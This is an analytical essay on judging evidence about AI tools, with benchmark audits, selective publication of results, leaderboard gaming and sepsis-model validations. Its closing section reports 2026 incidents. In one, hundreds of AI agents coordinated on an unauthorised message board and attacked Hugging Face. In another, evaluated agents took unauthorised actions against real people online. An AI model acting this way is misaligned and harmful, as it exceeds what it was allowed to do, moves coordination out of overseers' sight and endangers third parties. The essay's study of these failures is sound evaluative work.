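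One way to find out would be to test models on something unusual that was not in their training data, and see whether the results follow the common factor. Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what was in that data, so they can't easily tell what would be unusual.

### Two coding benchmarks with related faults

The history of SWE-bench Verified shows what can happen when a buyer checks one benchmark against another. The benchmark has 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and has to repair the code. The repair counts as correct if it passes tests taken from the original project.

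OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, which the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, usually because the tests rejected correct repairs. One test required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned.

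The auditors also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original repairs or the exact wording of some problems, so they had been trained on them. Bad tests lower a good model's score, while training on the answers raises it, and we can't tell from the best score of 80.9% how much each fault affected it. Comparing models from different developers doesn't help, because they had all been trained on some of the same problems.

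OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A buyer who saw scores of about 80% on both benchmarks would naturally have taken the second score as confirmation of the first.

OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have earned at least 10 percentage points of that score on broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests so incomplete that an unfinished repair can pass.

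The two benchmarks had similar faults because both take their tasks from the history of real software projects. Programmers in those projects write a test to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, so the test may require details that the task description leaves out. Moving from one benchmark to the other added only a little variety and did not remove this source of error, which was the most important one.

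A third benchmark built in the same way would probably have had the same faults. OpenAI found them through a different kind of evidence, by having people read the tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken. The agreement between these reviews is stronger evidence than the agreement between the benchmarks, because the engineers formed their own opinion of each task before seeing the automated analysis. But both reviews examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had already flagged, so neither could find a fault that the filter had missed.

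OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. That would remove the shared cause of problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, although the new authors will make their own mistakes.

### Fifteen ways to tell whether an answer is right

Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, compared how well different sets of indicators distinguish correct from incorrect answers. They computed 15 indicators while a language model was writing. Eight are traditional and measure the model's confidence in its words. Five are new and estimate how typical each word is of what a larger expert model would write. The other two combine the new and traditional measurements.

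Ermilova and colleagues trained small neural networks on every possible combination of the 15 and reported the best. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct answers that a network recognises as correct and the share of incorrect answers that it recognises as incorrect. Guessing gives 50%.

The tasks were medical questions, maths problems and short programs. In all six comparisons on medicine and maths, the best set from all 15 indicators beat the best traditional set by less than one percentage point. On medical answers from the model MedGemma, for example, the best set from all 15 reached 71.4% and the best traditional set reached 70.7%. On the short programs, the gain was about 21 points, from 62.4% to 83.0%.

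This large gain is probably misleading. The 62.4% for the best traditional set is strangely low, because elsewhere in the study a single traditional indicator reached 70.5% on the same programs and all eight together reached 79.5%. When Ermilova and colleagues added the new indicators to those eight, accuracy rose to 80.9%, a statistically significant but much smaller gain.

Reporting only the best sets also favours the larger pool, because it has many more chances to produce a good result by luck. Eight indicators can form 255 sets, and 15 can form 32,767, including all of those 255. When Ermilova and colleagues used every indicator in a pool, the eight traditional ones reached 72.9% on MedGemma's answers, and all 15 reached between 72.7% and 72.9%, depending on how they calculated the new ones.

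They conclude that the new indicators complement the traditional ones, and the results on programs modestly support this. The new indicators were largely uncorrelated with the traditional ones, so one might expect a bigger improvement under the variety-of-evidence thesis. But in six of the seven comparisons the new indicators were also less accurate on their own, and weak evidence adds little even when it is independent.

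The study also assesses single answers rather than whole systems. An indicator that picks out doubtful answers could be very useful to a nurse, but it doesn't show whether a hospital should buy the tool. All 15 indicators come from inside the same model. In Durán's scheme they are all technical, and none involves a check against medical knowledge or outside scrutiny. Small gains in this study are therefore only a weak reason not to collect his other two types of evidence.

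### More trials or another kind of indicator

The choice depends on which error is larger. A test result can be wrong by chance, because of which cases happened to be in the sample, or because of a fault that affects the whole test. Only the first error shrinks as the test gets longer. If the tool misses a proportion p of emergencies, the hospital tests n of them, and a fault typically shifts the result by b, the typical error is

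√(p(1 − p)/n + b²)

Suppose the tool misses 10% of emergencies, and the hospital thinks easy cases or lenient marking could shift the measured miss rate by about 3 percentage points.

| Evidence | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One test on 100 emergencies | 4.2 |
| One test on 400 emergencies | 3.4 |
| One test on 10,000 emergencies | 3.0 |
| Average of two tests on 100 emergencies each, with independent faults | 3.0 |

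Once the hospital has tested 100 emergencies, another 100 from a different source reduce the error as much as 9,900 more from the same source. But if it has tested only four, chance alone produces an error of 15 points. Extending the same test to 100 cases then cuts the total error from about 15 points to 4, while adding four cases from a different source cuts it only to 11. The error from chance equals the test's own error, b, when n is p(1 − p)/b², which is 100 in this example. If the hospital trusted the test to within one point, n would be 900.

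The statistical view is therefore right about very short records, and about longer ones when a test has few faults. But nobody can estimate b by running more of the same test. A second source is valuable partly because it reveals the faults of the first, as when engineers read the coding tasks and found faults in them. So a hospital should usually get at least one small piece of evidence from a different source before it pays for a very long test.

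If the hospital mainly doubts the laboratory's honesty, the best step may be to have another laboratory repeat the same test, as in Claveau and Grenier's example. The hospital can also check the test itself. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, include calibration among the ways to learn more from an imperfect instrument. For example, the hospital could run the supplier's test on an old tool it knows to be poor. If the old tool passes, the new tool's pass means very little.

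### A study that could settle the question

Neither the benchmark correlations nor the 15 indicators show whether varied evidence leads to better decisions about systems. Researchers could test this on several dozen triage tools that hospitals are about to introduce. For each tool, they would spend half the budget on a longer technical test and the other half on a shorter test, a review by physicians and an outside attempt to make the tool fail. They would publish a prediction of the tool's miss rate from each set of evidence, then follow patients for a year to see which predictions were more accurate.

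The study would have to include some tools that later failed, and the reviewers would have to work without seeing the test results. Otherwise their reviews might only repeat those results. The sample would also have to be large. With 50 tools, an estimated correlation of about 0.6 between predictions and outcomes has a standard error of about 0.09, so the study could detect a large advantage for either approach but would probably miss a small one.

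If the longer test predicted just as well, hospitals could skip collecting different kinds of indicator. If the mixed evidence predicted better, the next step would be to find out which part of it helped, since a physician's review costs far less than an outside attempt to break the tool.

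## What to conclude from results that are not published

Most hospitals can't commission a second test from another laboratory, so they have to judge a tool by what its supplier chose to publish. The brochure for the triage tool gives an accuracy of 94% but no false alarm rate. The supplier almost certainly knows that rate, because it had to mark the tool's answers right or wrong to calculate the accuracy.

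The adviser who only counts trials has nothing to count when a rate is unpublished, while the one who wants stated doubts answered would add the missing rate to the list of doubts. The hospital also needs to know whether the supplier's silence is evidence against the tool and, if so, how strong.

### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, argued that a buyer should assume the worst about anything a seller could disclose but doesn't. Suppose a laboratory gives every triage tool a grade from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each supplier can publish its grade or keep quiet but can't lie. If buyers assumed that unpublished grades were average, a 3, suppliers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing. The unpublished grades would then be 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so suppliers with a 3 would publish too. That would lower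 the average to 1.5, so suppliers with a 2 would publish. Only suppliers with a 1 would have no reason to publish, so buyers would be right to assume that an unpublished grade is a 1.

Economists call this unravelling. It works only if publishing is free, buyers know that every supplier has a grade, and buyers think the argument through. If these conditions held in practice, all but the worst suppliers would publish out of self-interest, and we would have little need for disclosure laws.

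Some suppliers withhold good results and some publish bad ones, so silence suggests that a tool failed but doesn't prove it. Suppose a tool is equally likely to have passed or failed a test, and suppliers publish 90% of passes and 30% of failures. Out of 100 passes and 100 failures, 10 passes and 70 failures stay unpublished. If a supplier has published nothing, the chance that its tool passed is therefore 10 in 80, or 12.5%.

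How strongly an unpublished result suggests a failure depends on how much more often suppliers withhold failures than passes. Here, they withhold failures seven times as often. If they published only 20% of passes and 20% of failures, most results would go unpublished, but the chance that an unpublished result was a pass would stay at 50%.

These rates are invented, but medicine has real ones. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the trial records that drug companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 it did not judge positive, journals never published 22, published 11 in a form that made them look positive, and reported three accurately. Only one of the 23 unpublished trials was positive, so anyone who assumed that an unpublished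 trial was not positive would have been right 22 times out of 23.

Turner and colleagues knew that every trial had taken place. A hospital often doesn't know whether the supplier ran a test, so the lack of a published result is much weaker evidence. The table uses the same rates as the example but varies the share of suppliers that ran the test.

| Share of suppliers that ran the test | Chance that a silent supplier's tool passed or would pass |
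|---|---|
| All | 12.5% |
| 90% | 21% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 10% | 48% |

A supplier with a bad result therefore benefits when buyers aren't sure whether it ran the test, so the hospital should ask. If half of all suppliers ran the test, and this one admits that it did but won't share the result, the chance of a pass falls from 39% to 12.5%.

### Whether people are suspicious enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling argument in a simple game. One player could disclose or withhold private information, and another had to act without knowing what had been withheld. In theory, only players with the worst information should have kept quiet, but the informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen. Their actions were strongly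 related to the beliefs they stated, so they were not just careless. The informed players were right on average about how the others would act, and how much they withheld depended closely on those expectations.

The players were too trusting without repeated feedback. Hospitals may be too trusting for the same reason, since they buy a triage tool only every few years and may never find out what a supplier withheld. Harvard Business Review's *Missing product information doesn't bother consumers as much as it should* adds that even people who notice a gap may not suspect the seller of hiding something unless the gap is strongly flagged.

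People also struggle to allow for evidence that they know is missing. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students short accounts of six legal cases and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors had read both sides' arguments, as had some of the students. The other students read at most one side's arguments in each case, and the instructions repeatedly reminded them of this. The arguments added no facts to the accounts, so these students could have worked out much of what was missing.

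On average, students predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's arguments, 9.5 after reading only the defendant's, and 11.3 after reading both. They also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right number. The range was 10.4 votes wide when they had read one side and 11.1 when they had read both. The difference is small, but students who knew less should have given the wider range. When another 203 students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video, the gap between the two one-sided predictions grew to almost five votes.

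Brenner and colleagues then found that one question reduced the bias. They asked half of a new group to say, before predicting, whether the other side's arguments would be stronger or weaker than the ones they had read. The gap between the one-sided predictions was 7.1 votes without this question and 2.7 with it. On average, students who answered it expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker, so the bias seems to come mainly from not thinking about that side. A purchasing committee could take a minute to guess the tool's rate of false alarms before it discusses the 94%.

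A brochure is harder to judge than a court case because it contains no reminder that there is another side. Psychologists call the failure to notice or allow for missing information *omission neglect*. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) had 98 business students read about three good features of a car and then divide 100% of importance among a car's features. Students gave the three features a combined 80.8% when the form listed only those three and "all other attributes", but 34.7% when it listed six more. The share should have been about the same on both forms. Students with the short form also liked the car more, rating it 1.65 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with 0.31 for those with the long form.

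Experts may do better. In another of the experiments, people who knew a lot about bicycles paid little more attention to the features they had read about than to other features. But only 18 of the 171 participants knew that much.

People who notice that information is missing often fill the gap with an inference and become more confident as a result, according to *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* (Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney, 2026). A manager might wrongly infer that a tool with 94% accuracy can't raise many false alarms, and stop worrying about them.

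The bias doesn't always favour the seller. Brenner and colleagues mention studies in which people seemed to replace a missing attribute with a below-average value, and so rated incompletely described products lower than fully described ones. Comparison also seems to make people more cautious. In the second experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, the average rating of a car described by a few good features fell from 1.29 to 0.66 when students saw it next to a car with a longer description. A hospital that compares several suppliers' figures is more likely to notice if one supplier has left out its false alarms.

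### Publishing the best of several results

A supplier can also mislead a buyer with a genuine result. If it tests a tool five times and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the true value, where the standard deviation is the typical error of a single score. If the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, the published score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. The excess is about 0.6 standard deviations for the best of two scores and 2.0 for the best of 27. Because the excess grows slowly with the number of tests, a supplier can gain a lot from just a few extra ones.

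A buyer who knows how many tests were run can adjust for how much picking the best score overstates the system's performance. Without that number, she can't tell the best of five scores from the result of a single test. If the score is the best of five, the reported margin of error will be too optimistic.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking users which of two anonymous answers is better. They collected records of about 2 million comparisons covering 243 models. The site let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. On the main leaderboard, the researchers found 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in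 the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

The researchers also entered two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the organisers. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would, on average, score about 22 points too high.

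Meta's 27 versions were probably not identical, so the version with the highest score was probably better than average as well as lucky. If differences in quality spread the scores as much as chance does, about half of the winner's lead over the average version reflects better quality. Customers benefit from this only if the company releases the winning version, and Singh and colleagues point out that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one available to the public.

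Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they acknowledge this. Their test with identical copies is still convincing, because the result is what we would expect statistically. Their simulation is weaker evidence of the effect's size, because they report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

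"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena limit how many versions a company can test privately, for instance to three at a time, and publish every score permanently. Publishing every score matters more, because readers could then count the attempts and correct for companies reporting only their best result.

### What AI developers leave out

Researchers have long tried to persuade developers to report results in a standard form. In 2018 a group at IBM proposed FactSheets, based on the declarations of conformity that manufacturers in other industries supply with their products. Researchers at Google soon proposed model cards, which briefly summarise what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups. Developers of the most capable models now publish much longer system cards, but they still largely choose what to include.

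*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model, from its training data to its effects after release. The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall is partly due to how the researchers measured transparency. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they changed the indicators, made several of them harder to meet, and added companies, including some with very low scores. But there is also some direct evidence of decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

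Companies usually publish results for many tests of abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much of its training data overlapped with its test questions. This omission is serious because OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that models from three companies had been trained on some of the answers.

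Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies that a company with little overlap should publish the figure and win customers from the others. None of the 13 companies does, perhaps because the overlap is large everywhere, or perhaps because the figure is hard to measure or customers don't ask for it. A buyer therefore can't use the figure to choose between them, but its absence is a reason to prefer tests with new questions.

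The index measures only disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its models are more reliable than other companies' models. A low score doesn't prove that a company's results are bad, either. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own transparency reports and worked more closely with the researchers scored considerably higher, which suggests that some information goes unpublished for lack of effort. They scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ended up in the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one.

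Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger the public, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This rule is useful because readers are much less likely to overlook missing information, an error known as omission neglect, when the document discloses the omission.

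The EU's AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to keep records of their test results for regulators and to publish a summary of their training data. It also classes systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Suppliers of these systems will have to tell buyers how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate, once this requirement takes effect. For now, the hospital's best option is to make disclosure of the false-alarm rate a condition of purchase.

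### When silence has an innocent explanation

A result may be missing because nobody had the resources to run the test. Following up every patient a tool did not flag takes months and requires access to medical records, so a small company may never have done it. In other cases, publishing would be harmful. A laboratory that tests whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus shouldn't publish the model's best answers.

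Evaluators may also hide their test questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of private evaluation, in which an organisation conceals some or all of how it tests models. Hiding the questions stops developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from finding faults like those engineers found in both SWE-bench benchmarks.

A buyer can check these explanations by asking whether a published figure depends on the missing one, as the triage tool's accuracy depends on its false alarms. If it does, the supplier must already have the missing figure, so neither cost nor the lack of a test can be the reason for leaving it out. She can also check whether similar companies publish the result, and whether this supplier published it for an earlier version. If the supplier reported false alarms for its last version but not for the new one, she has reason to ask why.

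If a supplier says it couldn't afford to test its tool, a hospital can offer to run the tool on the hospital's past intake notes. A supplier held back only by cost should welcome the offer. If it refuses, the hospital should become more suspicious, unless the supplier has another good reason, such as a legal problem with patient data.

A claim that results are too dangerous to publish is harder for outsiders to check, but danger seldom justifies complete secrecy. A developer can usually publish its overall conclusion and withhold the details, or share them with an evaluator who agrees to keep them confidential. It also needs to apply the same publication rule to good and bad results. If it always announced when a model could not help make a virus and otherwise said nothing, readers could infer from its silence that a model could. A developer that decides before the test what it will publish,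 whatever the result, avoids this problem and gives readers less reason to suspect it of hiding a failure.

### Registering tests in advance

Leading medical journals have reduced the problem since 2005 by refusing to publish a new trial unless its researchers registered it before enrolling patients. Anyone can then see that the trial exists, even if the results never appear. Registration puts the reader in the situation described in the first row of the table above, where the absence of published results is strong evidence.

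A register of AI tests could record the system's version, the source of the test cases, the rule for marking answers and the supplier's publication deadline. Recording the marking rule would help with evaluations like METR's of GPT-5.6 Sol, where the result depended on how the testers counted cheating. It would also stop a supplier from deciding after the test that "see a doctor the same day" is correct advice for an emergency.

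AI tests are much easier to run in secret than drug trials. A company can try its tool on a thousand cases overnight and register the test the next morning if it likes the result. Registering tests in advance therefore works well only if someone else holds the test cases and logs every attempt. Chatbot Arena's organisers already see every model that companies enter, so they could enforce a ban on withdrawing scores.

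How suspicious a buyer should be in the meantime depends on how often suppliers publish passes and failures. Researchers could estimate this by taking 40 tools whose suppliers have withheld a particular test result and running that test on each. If the tools passed about as often as comparable tools with published results, buyers could largely ignore the fact that a result was missing. If only five passed, the 12.5% in the example would be about right. However, suppliers would have to give the researchers access, and those with the worst tools would be the most likely to refuse, so the study would probably overestimate how often tools with withheld results pass.

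## Whether test results hold in use

Even if a supplier registered every test and published every result, its tool could still fail at the hospital. The tests took place before any nurse relied on the tool, usually on old records from somewhere else. The hospital has to decide whether such evidence, however plentiful, can replace evidence from use. Someone who only counts trials would say that it can, as long as the test cases resemble the hospital's own. Watson for Oncology often disagreed with clinicians abroad, which suggests that the cases can differ, but nobody established who was right. A sepsis alarm provides better evidence because several teams have measured how well it works.

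### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

In sepsis, a severe inflammatory reaction to infection damages the organs. Doctors can treat it, but it is hard to recognise early, so many hospitals use software to detect it. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a limit the hospital sets. Its maker, Epic Systems, supplies software to 56% of American hospitals and health systems.

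Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic based the first version of its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic put the model's AUC (area under the curve) at 0.76 to 0.83. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, and Wu and Zhang's face classifier scored 0.954.

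Hundreds of hospitals had adopted a model for predicting sepsis by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, including 2,552 with sepsis, and found that the model had an AUC of 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis patients, or 67%, although it flagged 18% of all patients. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had already treated most of those promptly. The model caught sepsis that doctors had not treated in time in only 183 patients, or one in 38 of those it flagged.

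Epic's figures and Michigan's differ by more than chance can explain. The Michigan result has a margin of error of 0.01, and Epic had data on about ten times as many encounters. The two sides counted different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

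Suppose doctors recognise sepsis in 70 of 100 patients and order antibiotics, and the model raises a patient's score once the order is in the record. A test on old records that includes these later scores will count 70 successes for the model, even though the doctors had already recognised sepsis in those patients. The Michigan team therefore excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

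The Michigan result shows that a very large test by the developer did not replace an external validation, which in this case needed only one hospital system's records. It doesn't prove that only use can expose a bad tool, because a physician who read Epic's definition could have raised this problem before any hospital switched the model on.

The differences between hospitals are a stronger reason to want local evidence. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside studies of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, matching Epic's own best figure. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), one of the studies with poor results, tested it in two county emergency departments. Some of the spread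 probably comes from different definitions of sepsis. Even so, a hospital that had read only one of these studies could have been badly wrong about its own results.

### A second version that did better

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then evaluated it in live use at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 over 227,091 encounters.

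| Health system | AUC | Score limit that catches 60% of cases | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients left out of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Epic's headline figure held up well this time, but a hospital would still have needed local data to set the alarm's limit. If Michigan had used Emory's limit of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The model can't reliably score the patients in the last column, who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of sepsis patients at Michigan instead of 60%.

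Tuttle and colleagues found that the result also depends on how researchers use the scores. They examined 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals that had not tuned the model. Its AUC was 0.86 when they judged it patient by patient. This common method takes each patient's highest score, from the eight hours before onset for those who developed sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore relies on knowing afterwards who developed sepsis.

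They then tested, hour by hour, whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. This is a preprint about one hospital group, and the four tuned models in the larger study reached 0.75 to 0.85 on a similar measure. But the 0.86 and the 0.62 describe the same software and patients. The lower figure would be more useful to a nurse who has to respond to each alert as it appears.

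Evidence from use can also misstate a model's accuracy. In the study of four health systems, a patient counted as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, so the model could help create the cases it is credited with predicting. Recorded sepsis did not rise after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. Conversely, if an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ damage, the records will show a false alarm.

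Tuttle and colleagues avoided both problems because the model ran silently, so no clinician saw its scores. The hospital could run its triage tool this way for a month to get results from its own patients and current notes. It would then mainly need to learn how nurses respond to the flags.

### What recalls can and cannot show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) looked for a pattern linking missing evidence to recalls across 950 AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Nearly all were cleared through a route that does not require a prospective test on people. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, many of them more than once. Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by that route.

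Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.7. If companies recalled 3% of validated devices, they would recall about 8% of the others. Healthcare Brew (2025) quotes a US health department spokesperson as saying the agency "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

Lee and colleagues' study was observational, so it could show that recalls were more common among devices without validation, but not that validation would have prevented the recalls. Careful companies may both run clinical studies and build better devices. Some companies may have validated a device without reporting it in the public summary. A recall also requires someone to notice a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls, which Lee and colleagues think may reflect pressure from investors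 to launch quickly. More hospitals may also use these companies' products, so more people can find the faults. The analysis adjusted for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, but not for how widely hospitals used each device.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 903 devices and found that companies had recalled 2.6% of those with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. Hardware is another possible explanation for this difference. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software.

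Suppose clinical studies make no difference, and companies recall 12% of devices with hardware and 2% of the rest. If 10% of the devices with a study and 55% of those without one contain hardware, the recall rates will be 3.0% and 7.5%, respectively. These rates are close to the real figures, although the shares are invented.

After adjusting for hardware and other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems had a 3.7% risk of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not. The plausible ranges, about 1% to 13% with a study and about 2% to 17% without, overlap almost entirely. Their statistical method shrinks weak effects, so the real difference may be larger. The evidence that validation itself prevents recalls is therefore weak, though there are other good reasons to validate a device.

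A regulator could test the causal claim by randomly selecting devices and requiring a clinical study for each. If the true recall rates were 2.6% and 7.8%, about 280 devices in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they were 3.7% and 4.9%, the test would need more than 4,000 in each group, far more devices than either study found on the market. Lee and colleagues suggest a more practical reform, in which clearances expire unless the company supplies confirming data. This would produce evidence about each device even if the general question remained unanswered.

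### How evidence ages after an update

A hospital's evidence about an AI tool comes from the version that someone tested. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a hypothetical tool that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient, transfer the patient to a specialist centre or wait. After eight months, new scanner software changes the images, so the supplier retrains the tool on recent cases. Its overall accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Doctors who had learned when to trust the tool don't know about this change.

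Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment if it alters the system's purpose, or if the supplier did not plan for it and it affects compliance with the Act. A change that the supplier planned and documented in the original assessment does not require a new one. The stroke tool's update could therefore be legal without a new assessment and still make the doctors' experience with the tool a misleading guide to its reliability.

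Ferrario and Hatherley propose that suppliers track several measures of a system and tell users when the total change since deployment exceeds a set limit. Suppose the stroke tool's accuracy rises from 94% to 95%, while the share of patients over 75 it recommends transferring rises from 10% to 16%. The changes add up to 7 percentage points, so with a limit of 5 points, the supplier would notify the doctors. If the supplier tracked only accuracy, the 1-point change would be below the limit and the doctors would not be notified.

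Comparing each version with the one first deployed catches small updates that together exceed the limit, even if none does so alone. But once a system has exceeded the limit, every later update may trigger a notice unless someone resets the baseline. A doctor who joined last month also needs a different comparison from one who has used the tool since the start. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the measures and limits to case-by-case judgement, and they want notices for clinicians to be short and to appear in the tool itself.

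Some of the hospital's evidence about its triage tool would survive an update:

| Evidence | After the supplier retrains the tool |
|---|---|
| Test cases and physicians' marking of the right answers | Still usable, unless the supplier trained the new version on them |
| Rates of missed emergencies and false alarms | Measure again, for each important group of patients |
| Physicians' review of what "emergency" means in the training data | Still valid if the definition and labelling are the same |
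| Nurses' sense of when to trust a flag | Valid only where the tool's behaviour hasn't changed |
| A certificate | Valid for the version examined, or for changes the certifier assessed in advance |
| The supplier's record of earlier updates | Still relevant, as evidence about the supplier |

Measuring again can take little work, because the hospital can run both versions on the same notes and physicians need to mark answers only where the versions disagree. The new version can miss an emergency only if the old one missed it too or the two versions disagree. Suppose earlier tests put the old version's miss rate at no more than 1%, and the two versions agree on all of the hospital's last 299 emergencies. By the zero-failure bound, they disagree on at most 1% of emergencies, so a cautious limit for the new version's miss rate is 2%.

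Evidence also goes out of date when the supplier leaves the system unchanged, because patients, equipment and note-taking habits change, so a hospital can't solve the problem by refusing all updates.

### What the 2026 incidents revealed

General-purpose AI agents are harder to test than a triage tool, because they can act on other people's computers and on one another. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they learned from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

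The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports findings that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were involved.

Tests that follow one agent at a time, such as those behind METR's time horizons, could not have revealed this. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start doing something forbidden during a task. A tester who watches 100 agents separately has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If 1,200 agents work at once, there is a 70% chance that at least one will start, and if they can message each other, others may join in. More single-agent tests would give a more precise estimate of how often an agent starts, but they would not show how many others join.

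The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident later that month. In 10 of its 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Its technical paper, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, reports that the attempts failed and that the institute knows of no real-world harm.

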